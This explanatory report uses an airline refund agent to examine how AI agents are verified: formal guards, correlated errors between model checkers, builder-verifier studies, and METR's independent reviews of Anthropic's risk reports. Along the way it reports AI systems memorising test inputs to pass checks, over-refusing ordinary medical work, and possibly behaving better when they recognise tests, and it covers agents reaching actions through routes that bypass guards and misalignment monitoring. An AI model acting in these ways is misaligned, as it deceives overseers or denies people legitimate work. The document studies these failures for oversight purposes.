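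The other facts that a guard checks can also go out of date. The customer's seat might change after the guard has confirmed that she lost her extra legroom. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 66 tasks in which, in 12% of runs, an agent checked something and then acted after it had changed. Countermeasures reduced this only to 8%. A refund guard can do better by reading the records and reserving the money in the same transaction.

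### Does every payment pass through the guard?

All these guarantees assume that the agent has no way around the guard. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It examined the code, settings, tests and documentation of 157 popular open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, the agent could reach similar powers by several routes, such as a command line, a browser and a plug-in. Of those 152, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but only 101 had explicit permission rules and only 106 had a way to isolate the agent's actions from the rest of the computer.

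A project's controls may not cover every route to an action. Dai and colleagues found 123 projects in which an action checked in interactive use might be reachable without that check through another mode, such as an automatic one. One project had a network interface that required no login and could run commands on the host computer. Although 137 projects had conventional tests, only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

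These figures don't show how often an agent gets around a guard. Dai and colleagues call the paths candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They couldn't see controls in hosted services, and they didn't measure how consistently reviewers applied the labels. The sample also leans towards coding agents, which have far more routes to guard than an airline's refund agent with a single tool.

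But the refund agent's tool may not be the only way to pay a refund. Clerks have their own screen, a nightly program may retry failed payments, and a developer may have a copy of the payment provider's key for testing. A guard built into the refund agent covers none of these routes. The airline should put the limit in the payment service and let only that service hold the key. Dai and colleagues similarly recommend attaching controls to what they protect rather than to each interface. A tester can then request 301 euros by every known route and check that each request fails.

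The guard's own records can't reveal a route that avoids it. Nandi and colleagues show this with pairs of payment histories that look the same to an auditor, even though one includes a payment that bypassed the service. The airline could still find that payment by comparing its records with its bank statements.

### Harm that breaks no rule

A perfect guard still allows every harmful action that the rules permit. In the banking tests of NOMOS, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent a payment to the wrong recipient. The policy allowed the payment because the customer had paid that recipient before. The airline's refund limit would likewise allow the 120 euros a customer claims, even if she isn't owed the money.

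An agent's reply can do harm even when the agent makes no tool call. In LEANGUARD's tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, but the guard did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the replies, which included wrong bill amounts, false statements of policy and manipulated diagnoses. For attacks that needed only a reply to succeed, the guard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%. A limit on refunds does not correct the question-answering agent's advice on lithium batteries, which is also given in a reply.

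The harness can write some of these statements instead of the model. For example, it can insert the refund amount from the payment record, so that the model can't misreport it. But most of what an airline tells its customers doesn't fit into templates, so the model will still write it.

### Checking a proof instead of its author

Formal methods can also check a model's output without requiring trust in the model. When a model writes a proof, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step, even if the model is unreliable. Similarly, aviation developers needn't qualify a software tool if someone verifies its output.

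Writing proofs by hand is slow. The original verification of the seL4 kernel took 22 person-years. CompCert, the verified compiler, took six, and its proofs run to 100,000 lines. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, an agent that writes such proofs for the checker Rocq. Another tool first turns a program and its specification into statements to prove. AutoRocq then proposes a step, Rocq accepts it or returns an error, and the agent tries something else or searches for a useful theorem. AutoRocq finished one proof in under three minutes, with 48 of its 59 attempts failing. Those failures only took time, but a refund agent's mistakes can lose money as soon as they happen.

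AutoRocq proved 30.9% of the statements from a standard set of test programs and 48.0% of a set of mathematical statements. It also proved 12 statements about code from the Linux kernel, while earlier tools proved between 2 and 10. The success rate for whole programs would be lower than for single statements, because a program is verified only when every statement about it has a proof.

Since the checker rejects any faulty step, the airline could ask a model to write both the refund guard and its proof. Someone would still have to read what the proof establishes, because Lean would accept a proof that each payment is at most 300 euros as well as one about the total. It would also accept a proof for a guard that refuses every refund, since that guard never exceeds the limit. The specification must therefore also require the guard to allow any positive refund that meets the rules and fits within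 the limit. Otherwise, the guard could block legitimate requests, as happened in LEANGUARD's medical tests. The guard there refused to register patients, and success on ordinary medical tasks fell to 0.3%, although every proof still held.

Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof, marked by the word "sorry", or add an unproven assumption. Sankar et al. and Nandi et al. both check automatically that their proofs contain neither. The airline should do the same, especially if a model wrote the proof and was told only to make the checker accept it.

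### Chaining guarantees of 99%

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to extend guarantees to parts of an agent that nobody can prove correct. Each layer of checks has a contract stating that if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a given probability. That guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

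Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The second checks whether the robot may act in the current situation, and cancels a visit if a medical procedure is under way in the room. The last controls speed and force as the robot moves. For a refund, the equivalent checks might be whether the policy allows it, whether the booking and payment systems are working normally, and whether the payment stays within its reservation.

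Suppose the first layer succeeds 99% of the time, the second succeeds in 99% of the cases where the first did, and the third in 99% of the cases where both did. The chance that all three succeed is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970

If the airline knows only each layer's overall success rate, the worst case is that no two layers fail on the same decision. The chance that all three succeed is then at least 100% − 3 × 1%, which is also 97%. At 10,000 refund decisions a day, that allows up to 300 failures. However reliable the other layers are, the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest one.

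For a claim this modest, testing the whole agent is quicker than using the chain. The airline could support a success rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence by running the whole agent 99 times without a failure. If it tests the three layers separately, it needs about 408 runs of each without a failure to have the same confidence in the combined result. But the chain shows which layer fails, and a change to one layer may not require retesting all three.

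Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are necessary because the information for each kind of check becomes available at a different time. For example, nobody can check whether a room is free before looking. This is a good reason to check at several stages, but it doesn't show that every stage needs a probability. They agree that a yes-or-no guarantee is better where possible, and the refund reservation has such a guarantee.

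These estimates have acknowledged limits. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent tests don't apply. The estimates also stop being valid when the provider replaces the model. If the same model works in several layers, one misinterpretation can affect all of them. This makes the calculated 97% too pessimistic, because failures that coincide affect fewer cases in total, but it is a problem for an airline that expects one layer to catch another's mistakes.

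Another problem is that an ordinary contract gives no guarantee when an assumption is even slightly wrong. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to how far the situation departs from the assumption. That requires a measure of distance, which exists for speeds and times but not for the meaning of a customer's message.

Their framework also covers only a single agent, while the airline has four that pass conversations to each other. A customer could mislead the triage agent into telling the refund agent that she has already proved who she is. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. The refund guard already does this for payments by ignoring what the triage agent wrote and looking for the matching one-time code.

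## Checking one model's work with another

A guard can stop the refund agent from paying too much, but it can't check whether the agent judged a claim correctly. The agent makes 10,000 refund decisions a day, so the airline's staff can read only a sample. The airline could have a second model read every run record and flag the decisions that look wrong, much as some developers use one model to check code another has written. This helps only if the second model catches mistakes the agent missed, and the two models may well miss the same ones.

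### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, any given pair of versions fails together on only one input in a million.

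Engineers already relied on this idea when Knight and Leveson tested it in 1984 (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, full journal paper published in 1986). On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. This check protects against a fault in one program, but not against a fault that makes both give the same wrong output.

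Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs had to read simulated radar points and use a fair amount of geometry to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. A 28th version, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

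Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' failure rates would predict about 127 such inputs. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places even when they work alone.

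Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating it. The original conclusion covered one small program and was only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

### The same experiment with coding agents

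In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those, 27 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

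Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different coding tools.

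Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. Mean failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

These results are compatible because a vote of three removes any mistake that only one member makes, even if failures aren't independent in general. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average number of failures per program would fall from 387 to about 173. In a group of three, the other two members outvoted this program unless one of them was also wrong, so no group failed more than 419 times. In 10,296 of the groups, at least two programs never failed, so those groups couldn't fail.

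Voting is much weaker against a mistake that many versions share. If a third of all versions have the same fault, at least two of three randomly chosen versions will have it about 26% of the time, which is only a little better than the 33% risk of picking one version. If 60% have it, voting raises the risk from 60% to 65%.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains on a wider set of 224 programming problems. With twelve models, voting among three programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. That was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped more than taking several programs from one model, while changing the prompt made little difference. The most reliable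 pair of models reached 97%, but one model in that pair reached 98% alone. If one model is clearly better than the others, the airline shouldn't let them outvote it.

### How often models are wrong together

Testers can run a program on a million inputs with known answers, but a model that checks refund decisions produces only a judgment that may be wrong. The reliability of that check therefore depends partly on how often models are wrong about the same decisions.

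*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

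A panel of judges has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's worth in independent votes is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors, the two judges came from different companies.

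People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. But when the nine judges chose the better of two replies, a task with fixed answers, together they were worth only 2.0 independent votes.

Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families each chose the better reply 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40), but the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, but its accuracy of 91.5% was still below the 93.3% of the GPT, Claude and Grok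 panel. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate. A checker that makes different errors therefore helps only if it is also accurate enough.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose a coding agent and its checker each miss 10% of the faults in a program. If they miss faults independently, 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But the faults the agent misses are probably harder to see than most. If the checker misses 60% of those, 6% of all faults (0.1 × 0.6) get past both.

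Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects this result to correlation. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The 6% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, which is also what Hossain and colleagues measured for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges. Their task was different, but their result shows that a correlation this high is realistic. The table shows the results for other checkers if the builder still misses 10%.

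| Faults the checker misses | Correlation with the builder | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 5.4% |
| 5% | 0.56 | 4.2% |

Halving the correlation removes nearly half of the shared misses, but most of that gain disappears if the new checker misses twice as many faults overall. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when pairs of open-weight models judged factual claims. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal computations, and pairing models from different families lowered the correlation under both. With the first method, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a checker from another family probably helps little by itself.

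### The same model with a fresh context

If another provider's model adds so little, the airline might ask whether the same model could check its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. As part of their normal routine, they checked their work on nearly every task, and when a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong results passed the check, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found.

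A separate run of the same model may do better. It starts with a fresh context, without the builder's reasoning, drafts or tests. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), this can help even though the weights are identical, because the checker can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on one claim at a time, and look up evidence that the first run never looked for. A refund agent that has sent a customer twenty sympathetic messages may no longer check which seat she was in, whereas a checker that starts from the booking records doesn't have those messages in its context.

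A fresh context doesn't remove a model's blind spots, though. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models check answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because it made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time.

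The models did better when asked to find one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, and then check only that detail. This caught 24% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the right ones. These were small models working on difficult images, so the figures probably don't apply to a refund agent, but the method might. It would be better to ask a checker which seat the passenger sat in than whether the refund was correct.

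*RubricRefine* (2026) tested an agent on tool-use tasks, with its work checked either by the same model or by one from another provider. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, succeeded 85.2% of the time when GPT-4.1 also did the checking and 86.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The second figure comes from only three trials, so the results don't show a real difference.

### The builder and the verifier

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested both kinds of separation in October 2026. They registered their two main hypotheses before the runs. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. For each, it read a specification of ten requirements and a few visible tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and revised them for up to five rounds.

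A verifier with a fresh context then worked in two phases:

1. It read the specification and the name of the class to test, but not the code. It wrote tests, which the researchers then froze.
2. It read the code and added more tests. It also received up to six mutants of the program that its tests had failed to detect.

If a test failed, the builder received the input, the result and the requirement the program broke, but not the test itself. The builder could fix the program or reject the reported failure as contrary to the specification.

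Sion and April measured the tests with 46 seeded faults. Each fault was a small change to a correct reference program. With the change, the program still passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. Sion and April wrote 14 of the faults, and models from two other companies wrote the rest. They also ran each service five times, which gave 15 programs, all of them correct. The last two columns show how many of these programs a rule of "release only if every test passes" would have blocked.

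| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after correcting the test harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, before seeing the code | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, with the code | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

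The fresh context helped catch a few subtle faults. The payment service gives each request a key so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice. The builder correctly tied this key to the user, but never tested what happens if the user logs in again. One seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, and another did the same to the markers used for paging through results. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-phase verifier caught them in six of the ten cases. An airline with the first fault could refund a customer twice if they logged out and tried again.

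Overall, the two-phase verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on 1, and the same on 34. On the loans service it made no difference.

GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own tests, so the result gives the airline no reason to pay for a different provider on principle. It doesn't show that a different provider makes checking worse, because it covers only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at the task. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens per program, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier.

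Writing tests before seeing the code was worthwhile. In the two-phase condition, 27 detections came from only the early tests, 7 from only the later tests, and 186 from both. The first phase also exposed gaps in the specification, such as whether an empty key is valid.

A mistake in the researchers' test harness caused most of the blocked programs. Some tests need a list of inputs, but the harness ran them with none, so they failed on every program, including the reference. In one run, the builder pointed this out and left its code unchanged. Correcting the mistake reduced the two-phase verifier's blocks from 14 to 8. Only 0.7% of its tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 tests is wrong is about 50%. A failed test should therefore go to a person, along with any objection from the builder, and not block a release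 by itself.

The study's main limitation is that the builder made no errors. All 15 of its programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the study measured whether the tests would catch a fault that someone introduced later. It couldn't measure whether a verifier catches the builder's own mistakes, or how often the release rule stops a faulty program. If the builder had misread the specification, a verifier with the same weights might have misread it in the same way, like the programs that calculated the wrong circle. A different model seems most likely to help in such a case, but the study didn't include one.

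Sion and April also propose a Verification Contract, a document that states what the developer must demonstrate before release. A person approves it before the builder starts. For the airline's identity check, an entry might read:

- Requirement: no refund without an identity check.
- Guarantee: the refund tool never pays unless the customer has entered a matching one-time code in the same conversation.
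- Evidence: tests with missing, wrong and expired codes, which must also detect every mutant of the guard.
- Open question: may a parent enter the code for a child's booking?

The verifier then reports which guarantees hold, which fail and which nobody has checked. The contract resembles the plan an aviation developer agrees with the authority before starting work. But the verifiers in the study worked directly from the specification, without a contract, so nobody has shown that using one leads to better release decisions.

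### A checker for the refund agent

Model judges are already about as good as people at some of this work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people label whether an agent's output met a stated requirement in 2,458 cases. On coding agents' runs, the best model scored 89.4%, averaged over requirements the agent had met and ones it hadn't. The human score was 90.5%. In one failure, the judge passed an agent that correctly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed its confidential instructions while refusing.

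Suppose the airline's checker catches 90% of wrong refund decisions and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If the refund agent makes 100 wrong decisions and 9,900 correct ones in a day, the checker flags 90 of the wrong ones and 990 of the correct ones. Only one flag in twelve marks a real mistake, but clerks read 1,080 decisions instead of 10,000. Ten mistakes get through. If the checker tends to miss the same things as the agent and fails to catch 60% of the agent's mistakes, 60 get through, and the clerks can't tell this from the flags.

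The airline can reduce that risk by controlling what each model sees. The checker should get the customer's claim, the booking records and the refund policy, but not the refund agent's reasoning. Before it reads the agent's decision, it should work out from the policy which facts would justify a payment, just as a tester might write tests before seeing the code.

The airline should also keep some test conversations from whoever writes the refund agent's prompt, whether that is a person or a model. Sion and April cite research in which coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones, in some cases because the program had memorised the test inputs. A prompt writer who sees every test conversation can likewise fit the prompt to those conversations without meaning to. The writer needs only examples of failures, which is what the verifiers passed on in the study.

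None of this shows how many mistakes the two models still share. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The airline can give each model two statements separately, "this customer is owed a refund" and "this customer is not owed a refund". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly accepted the same false one. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the check misses the mistake because their answers are consistent.

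To find those cases, the airline needs some decisions that people have judged, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. A random sample won't contain many mistakes, so staff should collect wrong decisions from complaints, daily reviews and tests, and run the checker on them. Suppose the checker passes 12 of 50 wrong decisions. Its miss rate on this agent's mistakes is then 24%, with a Wilson interval from 14% to 37%. If the collection is representative, between 14 and 37 of the 100 wrong decisions a day would get past the checker. Staff need to repeat the count when either model changes, because the new pair may share different mistakes.

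## Verification by an independent organisation

A second model may miss the same mistakes as the refund agent, and so may a colleague of the engineer who wrote the agent's prompt. The colleague might also notice a problem but keep quiet if the launch is next week and they both report to the same manager. Certified industries therefore give some of the checking to people the developer doesn't direct or pay. An airline that buys its agent from a supplier has the same reason to want an outsider's opinion.

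### Three kinds of independence

The international engineering association IEEE publishes IEEE 1012, a standard for the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware. In the current edition (IEEE, 2025), verification means checking whether the products of each development step meet that step's requirements, and validation means checking whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

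In these terms, the refund guard passed verification but failed validation, because it let a man collect his former partner's refund with her code. DO-178C deals almost entirely with verification.

In an earlier edition of the standard, IEEE (2004) divided independence into three kinds:

- **Technical independence:** The people who check the system took no part in developing it. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tests and tools.
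- **Managerial independence:** A separate organisation runs the checking. It decides what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without pressure from the developer.
- **Financial independence:** Someone other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer can't end an awkward investigation by stopping the money.

A check can have one kind of independence and lack another. Suppose the airline's supplier hires a testing company, lets it choose every test, and pays only after reading the report. The testers have technical independence and most of the managerial kind, but they lack financial independence, which gives them a reason to be lenient. IEEE recommends all three kinds for software whose failure could cause deaths or the loss of a whole mission.

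### Aviation and NASA

Independence in DO-178C mostly means that someone other than the author checks the work, though that person may be on the same team. At levels D and C, it applies only to quality assurance, such as checking whether the team followed its plans. Level B adds independent technical checks, and level A adds more, such as having someone other than the person who ran the tests confirm that the results are correct.

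The certification authority supplies the other kinds of independence, because it can refuse approval and the developer doesn't control its budget. But the FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' own employees, a practice that congressional investigators criticised after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

NASA comes closer to the full IEEE model. It set up a programme for independent verification and validation (IV&V) in 1993, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's rules require IV&V for its most important missions, for some others depending on their risk, and for any project that its chief of safety selects. The programme's analysts receive requirements, designs, code and tests while the project is still producing them, and concentrate on the parts where a fault would do the most damage. They check whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid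 doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong.

NASA's stated aim is for the analysts to reach independent conclusions based on objective evidence from the project's documents and code, the project's particular risks and what the software is meant to do. The project has to respond to their findings, but the analysts can't stop a launch themselves.

None of this depends on how the software works inside, so an organisation could do the same for a language model. The difficulty is getting a developer to agree to the terms.

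### Who controls a review of a frontier model

The most detailed outside reviews of leading AI models come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR reviews reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was low.

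The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers one part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of misalignment risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

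| Work | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Information that each company agreed to share | Companies could redact material, or leave the study without public notice |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other company data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |

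The four-company report is weaker because companies could withdraw quietly. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the evidence looked bad, readers wouldn't know. METR also left out some unflattering claims, but it was able to state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful in any audit because it lets readers judge how much the missing text matters.

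In the November assessment, METR couldn't give that reassurance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know that METR had more evidence than it published, but they can't check how well it interpreted that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

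Access improved in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese press that six people received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and other companies had already pledged to work with independent evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

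METR relies on donations and has not charged companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Avoiding fees and equity removes the usual financial conflict of interest, but an evaluator can do much less work without access, so a company that can withdraw access has some of the influence a paying client would have.

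Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw because of such conflicts. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

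METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that social ties haven't silenced it, though nobody can tell what a less friendly reviewer would have written. The objection that METR lacks authority is much stronger, because it can publish an unfavourable opinion but can't refuse approval as the FAA can.

### Checking an argument or repeating the tests

Independent reviewers can run tests or check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR has done both, and the results show that the two methods can fail in different ways.

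In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging such things about their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

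METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. So the conclusion was probably right, but the report's argument for it was inadequate. Someone who learned only that METR agreed would have missed this weakness in the argument, which was the most useful finding for the next report.

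The October review reached a similar conclusion about a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which can't count for much as an independent check.

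Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

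METR agreed because the model was too weak to do serious harm, so its opinion is little assurance about later models, which may be stronger. More of the opinion might have applied to them if it had been based on good safeguards or reliable training.

If METR had instead repeated Anthropic's alignment tests and got the same scores, this would have shown that Anthropic reported its results accurately. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could give both organisations the same misleading scores. Reviewers of an argument can ask whether the test results would have been different if the model were dangerous, and in this case they had doubts. However, they can't find a fact that the developer left out of the material it gave them.

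New tests also have limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the same kind of interface as ordinary customers. The model solved some tasks that no public model previously evaluated by METR had solved, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. This result is uncomfortable because the October review relied mainly on limited capability to judge the risk low.

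A reviewer with access to the company's own data can sometimes do better than either method. Anthropic's public August report said its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate of just under two and described exceeding two overall as "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

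METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning capability threshold. Neither repeating a public test nor checking the logic of the public report would have revealed the 1.97 figure.

### Four levels of audit

Reviews that differ this much need labels, or companies will describe them all as independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels. These levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas DO-178C's levels depend on the harm a failure could do.

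| Level | Access | Scope | Trust in the company's statements | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information | Mainly a particular system | Heavy reliance | Best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Risks across the company as well | Less reliance | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Enough to check much of what the company would otherwise just assert | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
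| AAL-4 | Enough to detect any deception that matters | As for AAL-3 | Auditors can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The wider scope matters because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example if someone steals it or if it acts badly in internal use. Access at the higher levels could include the model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

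Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for both technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and trials. One difficulty is that, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm that the model being examined is the one customers use, and that the company hasn't secretly trained another. The company owns the computers that hold the evidence, so auditors would need a way to check them without relying on the company's own records or exposing the weights to theft.

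Developers accept outside checking in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports third-party assessment as a supplement to a company's own evaluations. It also notes that giving outsiders access raises confidentiality and security problems, and that assessors need specialised expertise. Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show the information to evaluators and let them publish their reasoned conclusions.

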